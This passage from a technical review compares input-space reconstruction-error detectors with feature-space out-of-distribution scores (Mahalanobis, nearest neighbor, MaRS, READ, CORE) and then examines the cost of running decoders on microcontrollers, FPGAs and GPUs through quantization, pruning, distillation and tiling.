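| DUO | 0.897 | 197 | 0.28 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| Graham and colleagues | 0.817 | 350 | 3.62 |
| GEPC | 0.784 | 16 | 0.15 |

Results varied widely around the average. DUO reached 0.986 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the plain denoising error had ranked the images backward. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it reached only 0.657 against CIFAR-10 and 0.544, barely better than chance, against faces. The gain was clearest on larger images. With face photographs of 256 by 256 pixels as the ID data, DUO averaged 0.999 on animal faces and microscope images, compared with 0.826 for GEPC.

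Even at 0.28 seconds on an A100, 197 passes are far more than a small device can run for each input. RUE needs a single pass through its decoder. The diffusion model must also be trained separately on the ID data and, like a stand-alone autoencoder, has no connection to the task network.

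## How do input-space scores differ from feature-space scores?

A feature-space score measures how unusual the task network's internal activations are. The network computes these activations anyway, so the simplest such scores need no decoder and no training. But they can depend only on information the encoder has kept, whereas RUE compares a reconstruction with the input itself.

### Three feature-space scores

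Let z be the feature vector of an input, usually from the layer just before the prediction head. The Mahalanobis score is the distance from z to the closest class. Up to its sign, the version that Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *READ*, use is

M(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance of the training features around their class means. Denouden and colleagues used the same kind of distance but with one mean for all the data.

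The nearest-neighbor score makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, define it as

D_k(x) = ‖z − n_k‖₂

where n_k is the k-th closest feature vector in the training data. Detectors often scale all vectors to length one first.

The subspace residual measures how far z lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features. If the columns of U are those directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the residual is

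R(x) = ‖z − zUUᵀ‖₂ = √(‖z‖² − ‖zU‖²)

*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats this as a reconstruction error. The error is that of a linear autoencoder applied to features, so it too can be zero far from the training data.

Suppose a class has four training features, (−3, 0.1), (−1, −0.1), (1, −0.1) and (3, 0.1). Their mean is (0, 0), their variances are 5 and 0.01, and the main direction is the first axis. The three scores rank new feature vectors differently:

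| New feature vector | Mahalanobis score | Distance to nearest training feature | Subspace residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.9) | 81.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| (20, 0) | 80.0 | 17.0 | 0 |

The nearest-neighbor score does not distinguish the first two vectors, although (1, 0.9) is nine standard deviations off the axis. The residual does not detect (20, 0). The Mahalanobis score detects both (1, 0.9) and (20, 0), but it needs a reliable covariance estimate and assumes that each class forms one elliptical cloud.

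*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this problem has no general solution, because the best distance depends on the OOD data. A detector should use the second axis if the OOD inputs resemble (1, 0.9), but the first axis if they resemble (20, 0). A designer with only ID data cannot know which axis to use.

### Detail that the encoder discards

The same paper describes a second failure, in which the learned features do not distinguish OOD inputs from ID inputs at all. In the extreme case, called feature collapse, the encoder gives two different inputs the same features, so every score computed from those features is identical for both.

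RUE still differs between them. Let x be a familiar input and x′ an unfamiliar one with the same features. The decoder outputs the same reconstruction x̂ for both, so by the triangle inequality

‖x − x̂‖₁ + ‖x′ − x̂‖₁ ≥ ‖x − x′‖₁

If the two inputs are 10 apart and the familiar one has a RUE of 2, the unfamiliar one must have a RUE of at least 8. This holds for any decoder, however well it generalizes.

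DRUE has no such guarantee, because Xu and colleagues compute both of its reconstructions from the penultimate block's features. Although DRUE compares images, it cannot detect differences in detail lost before that block, and neither can a Mahalanobis score on the same features.

The guarantee for RUE covers the size of a difference but not its importance, so RUE could easily rank an image from a new camera as more novel than a new type of blood cell. A new camera changes a classifier's features less, because training keeps mostly what separates the known classes. This often helps detect new classes, but not always. For example, a network that separates cats from dogs by snout length might give a fox the features of a dog.

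### Rebuilding and comparing are separate choices

The review by Li and colleagues lists feature-based and reconstruction-based detectors as separate families. The categories overlap, because a detector can rebuild either inputs or features, and can then compare either of them:

| Method | What it rebuilds | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| RUE | Input | Input with its reconstruction |
| DRUE | Input, twice | One reconstruction with the other |
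| READ | Input | Features of the input with features of its reconstruction |
| MaRS, subspace residual | Features | Features with their reconstruction |
| Mahalanobis, nearest neighbor | Nothing | Features with stored training statistics or examples |

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, study why rebuilding features has often worked poorly. They blame the way detectors measure the error. MaRS works as follows:

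1. Pass the ID images through a frozen, pretrained image network and keep the feature vector z of each.
2. Train a small autoencoder on these vectors, minimizing ‖z − ẑ‖².
3. Compute the residuals r = z − ẑ of the ID data and their covariance Σ_r.
4. Score a new input by rᵀ Σ_r⁻¹ r.

The last step is a Mahalanobis distance on errors, so an error counts for more in a direction where ID inputs usually have small errors. If ID errors have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, an error of 1 in the first direction scores 1, while an error of 0.5 in the second scores 25. Ordinary squared error would rank them in the opposite order, at 1 and 0.25. On microscope images of cells, Di Salvo and colleagues found over 90% of the variance in ID errors in fewer than a third of the directions. The ratio of OOD to ID error was 1.64 times as large in the remaining directions as in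 those.

The tests of MaRS covered three kinds of medical image, using 384 features from a small vision transformer. For cell images, the three OOD groups were images from other scanners, images of other tumor types or species, and images of unrelated cell samples. For chest X-rays, the OOD images showed children instead of adults, and for skin photographs they showed a different group of lesions. The table gives the AUROC in percent. It omits the unrelated cell samples, on which these five methods all exceeded 99.8%, but its average includes them.

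| Method | Cells, other scanner | Cells, near OOD | Chest X-rays | Skin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRS | 93.4 | 83.4 | 94.0 | 59.2 | 86.0 |
| Mahalanobis on normalized features | 92.6 | 83.8 | 93.1 | 57.2 | 85.3 |
| Subspace residual | 92.1 | 82.9 | 92.9 | 57.3 | 85.0 |
| Nearest neighbor | 90.9 | 80.1 | 90.6 | 57.4 | 83.8 |
| Same kind of autoencoder, plain squared error | 86.5 | 77.8 | 92.7 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

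Replacing the squared error raised the average by 4.4 points, which supports the diagnosis. MaRS leads the Mahalanobis score by only 0.7 points. Di Salvo and colleagues call this lead statistically significant, but they count three runs on each of five datasets as separate pairs, even though the Mahalanobis score is the same in every run. Five datasets are weak evidence for such a small difference. MaRS does have a practical advantage because it needs no class labels.

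The weighting in step 4 would also work on input errors when there are few variables. The covariance matrix for a 224 by 224 color image would have 22.7 billion entries and fill about 91 gigabytes, while the matrix for 30 sensor readings has 900 entries. RUE on a sensor device could therefore use the weighting, although Di Salvo and colleagues tested it only on image features.

### Rebuilding pixels and comparing features

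READ makes the opposite choice to a pure feature autoencoder. Jiang and colleagues train an autoencoder on pixels, separately from the classifier, and pass both the image x and its reconstruction x̂ through the classifier. With z and ẑ for the resulting features, the reconstruction term is

E(x) = (z − ẑ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − ẑ)

A blurred blade of grass then matters only if the blur changes the classifier's features. The full score is M(x) + λE(x), where M is the Mahalanobis score from above. The weight λ is 0.5 if the image's compressed size falls within the middle 90% of compressed sizes in the training set and 1 otherwise, so reconstruction error counts more for unusually simple or complex images.

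Jiang and colleagues measured each part on the same classifier, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and averaged the results over nine OOD sets. The last column is the share of OOD images that pass when 95% of ID images pass.

| Score | AUROC | OOD images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction term E alone | 75.4% | 55.3% |
| Mahalanobis term M alone | 90.2% | 46.3% |
| M + E | 90.8% | 37.6% |
| With λ set by compressed size | 92.3% | 33.3% |
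| With small input changes that widen the gap | 93.4% | 28.5% |

The distance to the nearest class worked much better than the reconstruction term. Adding the reconstruction term barely changed the AUROC but reduced the number of missed images by almost a fifth, so it must have helped detect some images that the class distance alone missed. With a classifier retrained to form tighter classes, the class distance alone reached 97.2%, the reconstruction term only 59.1%, and their sum 97.5%. A reconstruction can therefore add little when the features already suit the task.

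Neither term detected near-OOD inputs well. On CIFAR-100 images, which are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images, the full method had an AUROC of 79.2%, compared with 87.8% when the largest softmax probability was used as the score. Jiang and colleagues observe that the autoencoder reconstructed such images about as well as familiar ones.

### Sensor faults and simple images

Feature-space scores can also fail on inputs that look nothing like the training data. Peng and colleagues trace this to neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's features to converge toward their class means late in training. Nearly all the remaining variation then lies in the few directions that separate the classes. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, they found that the main directions held 99.8% of the variance, 490 times as much as all the others combined. For CIFAR-10 the ratio was 28.

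A fault that affects only the directions in which familiar inputs vary little barely changes an ordinary distance. Suppose the nearest-neighbor distance of a familiar input averages 1.0 in the main directions, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.05 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If a sensor fault raises the second distance to 0.3, the combined distance rises only from √(1² + 0.05²) = 1.001 to √(1² + 0.3²) = 1.044, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The second distance alone is 12.5 standard deviations above its average. Peng and colleagues therefore compute a nearest-neighbor score for each set of directions, standardize both scores on ID data and average them, a method they call D-KNN.

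They tested it on CIFAR-100 images with artificial corruptions, treating the clean images as in-distribution. The table shows AUROC (%) for four of the seven corruptions and the average over all seven.

| Method | Gaussian noise | Low contrast | Frost | Zoom blur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 79.7 | 70.7 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 74.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.1 | 84.1 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
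| Nearest neighbor | 93.4 | 84.9 | 82.6 | 76.6 | 86.4 |
| D-KNN | 94.9 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 77.6 | 87.7 |

The improvement on noise reported in the abstract, from 79.7% to 94.9%, is measured against the softmax baseline. Plain nearest neighbors already reached 93.4%. Separating the directions helped with every corruption, but only by one or two points. All four methods missed many blurred images.

The effect was larger for handwritten digits, which are simple and unlike anything in CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 43.4%, worse than chance, while D-KNN raised the nearest-neighbor result from 95.4% to 99.3%. The softmax baseline reached 99.4%. With a DenseNet, however, softmax fell to 76.5%, and plain nearest neighbors did slightly better than D-KNN. Failure to detect simple images therefore depends on the network and the score, so a designer has to test for it.

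Peng and colleagues also prove that the detection error vanishes as the spread of ID scores goes to zero, assuming the gap between average ID and OOD scores stays above a fixed value. If the encoder also squeezes the OOD features toward a class mean, the gap shrinks too, and the proof no longer applies.

Earlier layers of the network still contain much of the missing information. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the activations of several layers of an ImageNet classifier, allowing only a few latent units to be active at once. Their score compares the active units with the average pattern for the predicted class and averages the similarity over the layers, without using the reconstruction. In a vision transformer, corrupted images largely overlapped with clean ones in the final layer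 but were easier to separate in layers 4 and 7. Textures were also easiest to detect in earlier layers, while NINCO, a set of objects from classes outside ImageNet, was easiest to detect in the last.

Including the intermediate layers improved the AUROC on every dataset. For new kinds of image, the method averaged 92.4% on the transformer, compared with 89.4% for Mahalanobis and 87.4% for nearest neighbors. On a ResNet-50, it averaged 89.6%, practically the same as the 89.3% for a method that combines the subspace residual with the logits. A feature-space detector can therefore recover some low-level detail by using more layers, but it has to store statistics for each one.

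A detector that scores in the input space can also miss such faults. For example, the VAE of Yamaç and colleagues scored blurred photographs as more familiar than sharp ones.

### Comparisons on the same data

Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, computed both kinds of score with one network, a vector-quantized VAE, which replaces each latent vector with the closest entry in a learned list called a codebook. The input-space score is the reconstruction error, and the latent-space score is the distance to the codebook. A transformer predicts from the sequence of codebook entries whether a weld is satisfactory.

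The inputs were current and voltage recordings from arc welding. Hahn and colleagues trained on 48,758 welding cycles from overlap joints, where one metal sheet lies on another, and used 104,531 cycles from T-joints as OOD data. They did not report AUROC. Their own measure depends on the F1-score, which combines the precision and recall of the quality prediction:

score = 1 − F1(OOD) / (1.5 · F1(ID))

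The score is high when the network predicts well on ID data and badly on the data identified as OOD. Over five training runs, the results were:

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Transformer's surprise at the next codebook entry | 0.35 ± 0.08 |
| Largest softmax probability | 0.30 ± 0.03 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.28 ± 0.07 |
| Distance to the codebook | 0.20 ± 0.08 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.05 ± 0.14 |

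Reconstruction error did better than the two latent distances, although its lead over the codebook distance is about the size of the spread between runs. The formula gives a score of 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33, when the network predicts equally well on both groups. Reconstruction error and both latent distances scored below that, so none of them identified the welds on which the network did worse. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the network reconstructed T-joint signals well even though it classified them poorly, which contradicts RUE's assumption that good reconstructions come with good predictions.

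*BMAD* (2023) compared how well detectors trained only on healthy cases found disease in brain, liver, eye, chest and tissue images. Feature-based methods did better overall than those that reconstruct pixels, though no method was best throughout. The paper suggests that pixel errors may not reflect abnormalities that are visible only in context.

Some of that advantage may come from weak baselines. In *MedIAnomaly*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a simple image autoencoder that reached an AUROC of 96.4% on OCT2017, a set of retinal scans that *BMAD* also uses. An earlier paper had reported 83.0% for an autoencoder on the same set. On pictures of the digestive tract, the *MedIAnomaly* autoencoder reached 99.5%, more than several complicated methods. Feature methods in this field also usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so comparing them with a small autoencoder trained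 from scratch tests the effect of the extra training data as well as the choice of space.

Cai and colleagues expect features to separate diseased from healthy images better than brightness values do, because an anomaly can stand out more in features. But a network that reconstructs features can still reconstruct unfamiliar ones too well. Cai and colleagues cite work on an "identical shortcut", through which a network learns to copy its input features whether or not they are familiar.

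The papers that proposed DRUE and egRUE do not settle the question either, because they compare their scores mainly with softmax, Bayesian, evidential and ensemble methods. A large lead over softmax entropy is little evidence of how a method compares with feature-space scores. In the MaRS experiments, the softmax baseline averaged 55.8% and nearest neighbors on the same features averaged 83.8%, so a new method could score 25 points above the first and still be below the second.

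### Maps, training and labels

An input-space score gives one error per pixel or sensor reading, whereas a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbor score on a single feature vector gives one number for the whole input. Feature maps that keep their spatial layout can give a score per position, but they have fewer positions than the image has pixels. The last convolutional block of ResNet-18 has 7 by 7 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so neighboring positions are 32 pixels apart. Cai and colleagues warn that such maps lose the outlines of small lesions. Detectors therefore often combine several layers, but the choice of layers then favors lesions of a certain size. An error per reading is more directly useful than any of these feature-space scores to a technician looking for a failed sensor.

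RUE requires training a decoder but doesn't need labels. The Mahalanobis score requires labels but only one pass over the training data to compute means and a covariance. Nearest neighbors and the subspace residual need neither labels nor gradient training. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) learns two feature subspaces, one from ID data and one from examples of outliers. An input is suspicious if the outlier subspace rebuilds it well relative to the ID subspace. This could catch a vector like (20, 0) if the outlier examples cover that region, but the paper offers no guarantee for kinds of OOD input that the examples don't include.

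### How much a feature-space detector has to store

A decoder's size does not depend on the number of training examples. For feature-space scores, memory ranges from a few megabytes to more than a small device can hold. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images, the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 and four bytes per number, the main items need:

| Stored item | Numbers | Memory |
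|---|---|---|
| One vector per class | 1,000 × 2,048 | 8 MB |
| One shared covariance matrix | 2,048 × 2,048 | 17 MB |
| Features of 1% of the training images | 12,812 × 2,048 | 105 MB |
| Features of all training images | 1.28 million × 2,048 | 10.5 GB |

A Mahalanobis detector needs the first two items, which take up about 25 MB. A nearest-neighbor detector needs one of the last two. MaRS is smaller because its network has only 384 features. Its autoencoder and covariance matrix together contain about 345,000 numbers, or 1.4 MB.

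In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) tested nearest-neighbor detection with only some of the training features stored. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the average AUROC over eight OOD sets was 77.8% with all the features, 37.0% with 10% of them and 44.8% with 1%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to hubness, a property of high-dimensional spaces in which a few points become the nearest neighbors of very many others. An OOD input can then appear close to the training data simply because it is close to a hub.

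CORE itself needs only one direction per class, about 8 MB for ImageNet. It starts from the fact that the logit of the predicted class depends only on the part of z that lies along that class's weight vector w. The rest of z is

z⊥ = z − (zᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

Yang and colleagues found that z⊥ tends to point in a similar direction for all training images of a class. They store the average direction and measure the cosine of the angle between it and a new input's z⊥. Suppose w is (1, 0, 0) and the stored direction is (0, 0.8, 0.6). The feature vectors (4, 0.6, 0.8) and (4, −0.6, 0.8) both have a logit of 4, but the cosine is 0.96 for the first and 0 for the second. CORE standardizes this cosine and adds it to the standardized energy, log Σ_c exp(logit_c), which measures confidence. A low sum indicates an OOD input.

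The table compares average AUROC in percent over eight OOD sets for each network. The ImageNet detectors used 1% of the training data.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 78.2 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 85.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 66.3 | 77.5 | 63.6 | 77.2 | 87.9 |
| Mahalanobis, normalized features | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
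| Nearest neighbor | 81.5 | 80.8 | 73.0 | 44.8 | 83.6 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 |

Scaling the features to length one made the Mahalanobis score much more dependable, and on ViT-B/16 it came within 0.2 points of CORE. CORE's main benefit is that it does well on every network while using very little memory. On CIFAR-100, a method that adds Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores was better still on ResNet-18, at 87.7%, but it dropped to 71.2% on ViT-B/16.

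### When to use each, and when to combine them

Input-space scores suit devices whose normal inputs look much alike, such as a fixed camera or a set of machine sensors, and whose likely problems are faults in the signal. They can detect a change that the encoder has erased, and they show where it is. Feature-space scores are better when normal inputs vary a lot in appearance and the danger is a new kind of object. Consistent with this, Orglmeister and colleagues found that their image reconstruction did better than nearest neighbors on digits but clearly worse on varied photographs, though poorer features explain part of the gap.

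Combining scores helps only if they fail on different inputs. CORE's two parts averaged 80.6% and 81.3% alone and 84.9% together. The measured correlation between the parts was 0.30 to 0.40. Yang and colleagues argue that the parts fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular components of z, but the energy also includes the logits of all the other classes, which depend on z⊥. Both parts also read the same final features, so they fail together if the encoder gives an unfamiliar input the features of a familiar one. A reconstruction error that uses the input could detect such an input. READ's reconstruction term compares only features, so it would do so only if the classifier treats the reconstruction differently from the original.

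Scores must be on a common scale before they are added. READ adds two distances that use the same covariance, while CORE and Javid and colleagues standardize each score on ID data. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) combines the reconstruction error of a VAE trained on radar echoes from the sea with the score from a classical filter that tests for the known shape of a target's echo. It converts each score to a p-value, the share of ID inputs that score at least as high, and takes a weighted sum of the negative logarithms of the two p-values. With weights of one half, p-values of 0.01 and 0.2 give −½(ln 0.01 + ln 0.2) = 3.1.

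P-values put any two detectors on the same scale, even if one produces a few extreme scores that would distort a standard deviation. The two p-values are usually not independent, because a rough patch of sea can raise both scores. Rouzoumka and colleagues therefore set the alarm threshold from the combined scores of target-free echoes instead of a formula that assumes independence.

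## How much does the decoder cost, and how far can it be shrunk?

A decoder needs storage for its weights, working memory for its activations, and time and energy for its arithmetic. RUE needs few other extra resources, because the task network computes the features anyway. A stand-alone autoencoder also has to run its own encoder.

### A sound detector on a microcontroller

MLPerf Tiny is a standard benchmark for machine learning on very small devices. One of its tasks is to detect faulty toy cars by their sound, and MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* gives the target as an AUROC of 0.85. The reference solution is an autoencoder. Its input is a window of five consecutive slices of sound with 128 frequency bands each, or 640 numbers. The encoder has four layers of 128 units and a bottleneck of 8, and the decoder mirrors it. Leaving aside a few thousand additive constants, the weights are:

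| Connections | Encoder weights | Decoder weights |
|---|---|---|
| Between 640 and 128 units | 81,920 | 81,920 |
| Three times between 128 and 128 units | 49,152 | 49,152 |
| Between 128 and 8 units | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Total | 132,096 | 132,096 |

The network has 264,192 weights, half of them in the decoder. They take up 1.06 MB at four bytes each and 264 KB at one byte. The network uses every weight once per window, so each window requires 264,192 multiplications and about as many additions.

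Angioli, Persson and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing*, ran the one-byte version on a microcontroller with an 84 MHz processor, 512 KB of flash storage and 96 KB of working memory. It took up 270 KB of flash; the four-byte version would not have fit. Processing one window took 24.5 milliseconds, or about 7.8 clock cycles per weight, and used an estimated 1.828 millijoules. Since a new window arrives every 32 milliseconds, the detector kept the processor busy 77% of the time. If the decoder's share of the time and energy matches its share of the weights, attaching a decoder of this size would add about 12 milliseconds and 0.9 millijoules to each prediction.

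The network needs little working memory. To compute a layer, the device has to hold only that layer's inputs and outputs. Memory use peaks at the last layer, where the device holds 128 inputs, 640 outputs and the 640 original values to compare them with, a total of 1,408 bytes at one byte per value. *MicroNets* (2020) reports 4.7 KB for the same network in practice, still a small part of 96 KB. Storage is the tighter limit. In that study, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 512 units raised the AUROC only from 84.8% to 87.1%, but the weights grew to 2.2 MB, more than any of the microcontrollers tested could store.

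Angioli and colleagues shrank the unquantized autoencoder's input to one slice of sound at a time, which halved the arithmetic but lowered the AUROC from 0.903 to 0.810. They also tested a detector with no decoder, which feeds the slices one by one into a small recurrent network with fixed random weights and computes a Mahalanobis distance on its final state. With the same input as the autoencoder, this detector took 3.6 milliseconds per window and reached an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.860 for the one-byte autoencoder. With single slices of 32 bands, it took 0.32 milliseconds and 24 KB and reached 0.869. The test set has only 248 recordings, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance, but the difference in computing requirements is clear.

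### An image decoder

Image decoders, by contrast, have few weights but produce large outputs and need many multiplications. They usually consist of convolutions, which apply the same weights at every position of the image. A 3 by 3 convolution with 32 input channels and 32 output channels has only 3 × 3 × 32 × 32 = 9,216 weights. But at a resolution of 224 by 224, it outputs 32 × 224 × 224 = 1,605,632 values and uses each weight in 50,176 multiplications.

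| | Whole sound decoder | One image layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 132,096 | 9,216 |
| Values in the output | 640 | 1,605,632 |
| Multiplications | 132,096 | 462 million |

This layer's output takes 1.6 MB at one byte per value and 6.4 MB at four. Even the smaller figure is about 16 times the microcontroller's working memory. At 7.8 clock cycles per multiplication, the layer would take 43 seconds. The photograph's 150,528 color values alone exceed 96 KB, even at one byte each. Decoding images of this size therefore requires a larger device, such as a single-board computer with a small graphics processor (GPU), or a design that avoids full-size layers.

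### Running DRUE's decoder twice

DRUE needs little more storage than RUE. Its two decoders share all their weights except those of the block g₀, so together they are the size of one decoder that starts from the last block. But the arithmetic nearly doubles, because the device runs the shared part G₁ once for each reconstruction. If g₀ accounts for a fifth of one decoder's arithmetic, DRUE does 2 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8 times as much decoding arithmetic as RUE.

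A GPU can process both reconstructions together and read the shared weights only once, but it must then store two sets of activations. A microcontroller would compute them one after the other and keep the first reconstruction until the second is ready. That takes no more memory than RUE, which must keep the input instead. Since Xu and colleagues found that DRUE had almost no gain in AUROC over RUE, the second reconstruction is hard to justify on a small device unless DRUE's error maps prove more useful.

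### Fewer bits per number

Quantization replaces each weight w with a whole number q = round(w / s), where s is a fixed step size. With s = 0.01, a weight of 0.734 becomes 73, which stands for 0.73. Storing each q in 8 bits allows 256 different values and takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit floating-point number. The device can then do most of its arithmetic with integers, which is usually faster on a small processor.

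There are three common ways to choose the step sizes:

- Dynamic quantization fixes the steps for the weights in advance and computes those for the activations anew for every input.
- Static quantization also fixes the activation steps, using a sample of typical inputs.
- Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding while the network learns, so that the weights can adapt to it.

In tests by Angioli and colleagues, quantization lowered the sound autoencoder's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.860, which was still above the target. Using 64 frequency bands instead of 128 lowered the AUROC from 0.903 to 0.861, and adding quantization lowered it further to 0.831, below the target.

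A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a designer can reconfigure, can use any number of bits to represent a value. Govorkova, García Pardiñas and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Low-Latency Machine learning on Radiation-Hard FPGAs with hls4ml*, built an autoencoder that compresses a pulse from a particle detector from 32 samples to two numbers. Its reconstruction error fell steeply as the precision rose from 2 to 8 bits and leveled off at about 10. They quantized only the encoder, because the decoder does not run on the chip. Their goal was to compress data rather than detect unusual pulses.

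A quantized decoder can still compute its score on the chip. The autoencoder in *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) uses only integers and compares its output with its input on Loihi 2, a chip modeled on networks of nerve cells. The chip then needs to send only a score or an alarm.

Static quantization cuts off values outside the range of the sample data, which can affect the error on unfamiliar inputs. Take the earlier autoencoder that replaces two sensor readings with their average, and suppose the range is 0 to 5. If the device cuts the reading (100, 100) down to (5, 5) before both the encoding and the comparison, the error is zero. If it instead compares the reconstruction (5, 5) with the original reading, the error is 190. The unquantized network would have copied (100, 100) perfectly, with an error of zero. The device should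 therefore compare the reconstruction with the original input, before any values are cut off.

Under RUE, quantizing the decoder leaves the predictions unchanged. Quantizing the task network changes its features, so it is safer to quantize it first and then train the decoder on the features the device will produce.

### Removing weights

Pruning removes the weights that contribute least, often the smallest ones. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero regardless of their position. The memory saved is smaller than the share of weights removed, because the device also has to store the positions of the remaining weights. If half of the sound decoder's 132,096 one-byte weights remain, and each needs another byte for its position, the total is still 132,096 bytes. Using a single bit per original position to show whether its weight remains reduces the total to 82,560 bytes, a saving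 of 37.5%.

Structured pruning removes whole units or channels and leaves an ordinary, smaller network, so there is no need to store a list of the remaining weights' positions. If the sound decoder's hidden layers shrink from 128 to 64 units, it has 8 × 64 + 3 × 64 × 64 + 64 × 640 = 53,760 weights, which reduces storage and arithmetic by 59%.

The review *Real Time FPGA Based CNNs for Detection, Classification, and Tracking* (2025) reports that unstructured pruning slows FPGAs down by making memory access irregular, and cites an object detector for which setting a large share of the weights to zero did not guarantee a speedup. Very small networks are an exception when the chip has a separate circuit for every weight, because the designer can leave out the circuits for the zero weights.

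### Training a smaller decoder

In knowledge distillation, a small student network learns to imitate a larger teacher. For RUE, the teacher would be a large decoder g, and the student would be a small decoder g_S that takes the same features as input. Training could minimize the distance from the student's output to the teacher's reconstruction x̂ instead of to the input x.

This probably helps less than it does for classifiers. With the best possible teacher, which outputs the average training input with the same features, the student's expected error splits into two parts:

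E‖x − g_S‖² = E‖x − x̂‖² + E‖x̂ − g_S‖²

The first term on the right does not depend on the student, so training on the inputs and training on the teacher's reconstructions have the same optimum. Distillation only removes random detail from the training target, which can matter when data are scarce. A classifier's teacher adds information about how similar the classes are, but a decoder already has a full image as its target.

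A student that imitates its teacher well can still be poor at detecting anomalies. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) cites earlier work on the risk that a student imitates its teacher too closely on anomalous inputs, and so generalizes to inputs it should fail on. The paper's own autoencoder uses the features of a trained defect detector only during training, and its score is still its reconstruction error. A student can also learn to predict the score directly, as in *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* (2026), so the device needs no decoder.

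A designer can also make the whole network smaller. In *Open-source FPGA-ML codesign for the MLPerf Tiny Benchmark*, Borras, Di Guglielmo and colleagues (2022) could not fit the sound autoencoder on a small FPGA. Even a simplified version needed about four times the available lookup tables, the chip's basic logic units. They cut the input from 640 to 128 values, the hidden layers from nine to five and their width from 128 to 72, and used 6 to 12 bits per number. The smaller network had 22,285 parameters and kept its decoder.

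The smaller network took 19 microseconds and 30 microjoules per window, compared with 24.5 milliseconds and 1,828 microjoules for the full-size network on the microcontroller. It was about 12 times smaller, which explains only part of the difference in speed. The AUROC fell from 87.1% to 83.3%, just below the benchmark's target.

### Avoiding full-size image layers

For images, changing the design of the decoder can save more than compressing it:

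- Rebuilding a smaller picture. At 56 by 56 pixels instead of 224 by 224, a 32-channel layer has 100,352 values, a sixteenth as many. The detector compares the reconstruction with a reduced copy of the input, so it can no longer detect faults that disappear in the reduction, such as slight blur. It also ignores fine familiar detail, which would otherwise raise the scores of ID images.
- Cheaper convolutions. A depthwise separable convolution first filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels at each pixel. With 32 channels, it has 32 × 9 + 32 × 32 = 1,312 weights instead of 9,216, and needs a seventh of the arithmetic. The size of its output stays the same.
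- Larger enlargement steps. Decoders often double the resolution from layer to layer. Going straight from 56 to 224 pixels skips the layers at 112.
- Working tile by tile. RUE is a sum over pixels, so the device can rebuild one tile, add its error to a running total and discard it.

Tiling saves the most working memory. Suppose the decoder ends with the 32-channel layer described above and a 3 by 3 convolution that outputs the colors. To rebuild a tile of 32 by 32 pixels, the color layer needs 34 by 34 positions from the 32-channel layer, which needs 36 by 36 positions from its own input. With 32 channels and one byte per value, this takes 36,992 + 41,472 = 78,464 bytes instead of several megabytes. The 32-channel layer does about 13% more arithmetic because neighboring tiles overlap. Tiling doesn't work with a layer that normalizes by the average over the whole image, because the device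 would need all the tiles before it could finish any of them.

Nan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Medical Image Retrieval via Knowledge Consolidation*, attached a light decoder to an encoder for searching medical images. They enlarged the features in bigger steps, by factors of 2, 4 and 4, to reduce computation. The system flagged 402 of 500 OOD images, compared with 87 when it relied only on its search codes. Most of these images were easy cases, such as eye photographs and everyday objects among CT scans. Nan and colleagues did not test a heavier decoder, so it is unclear whether the light design reduced accuracy.

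What each method saves depends on the chip:

| Method | Microcontroller | GPU | FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits | A quarter of the weight storage at 8 bits, and faster integer arithmetic | Half the memory at 16 bits; 8 bits help only if the chip supports them | Smaller circuits, at any number of bits |
| Unstructured pruning | Some storage, rarely any time | Rarely any time | Circuits, if each weight has its own; otherwise little |
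| Structured pruning or a smaller decoder | Storage and time | Memory and time, though very small layers leave much of the chip idle | Circuits and time |
| Tiling | Working memory, for slightly more time | Little, as memory is usually sufficient | Memory on the chip |

### Compressing a robot's detector

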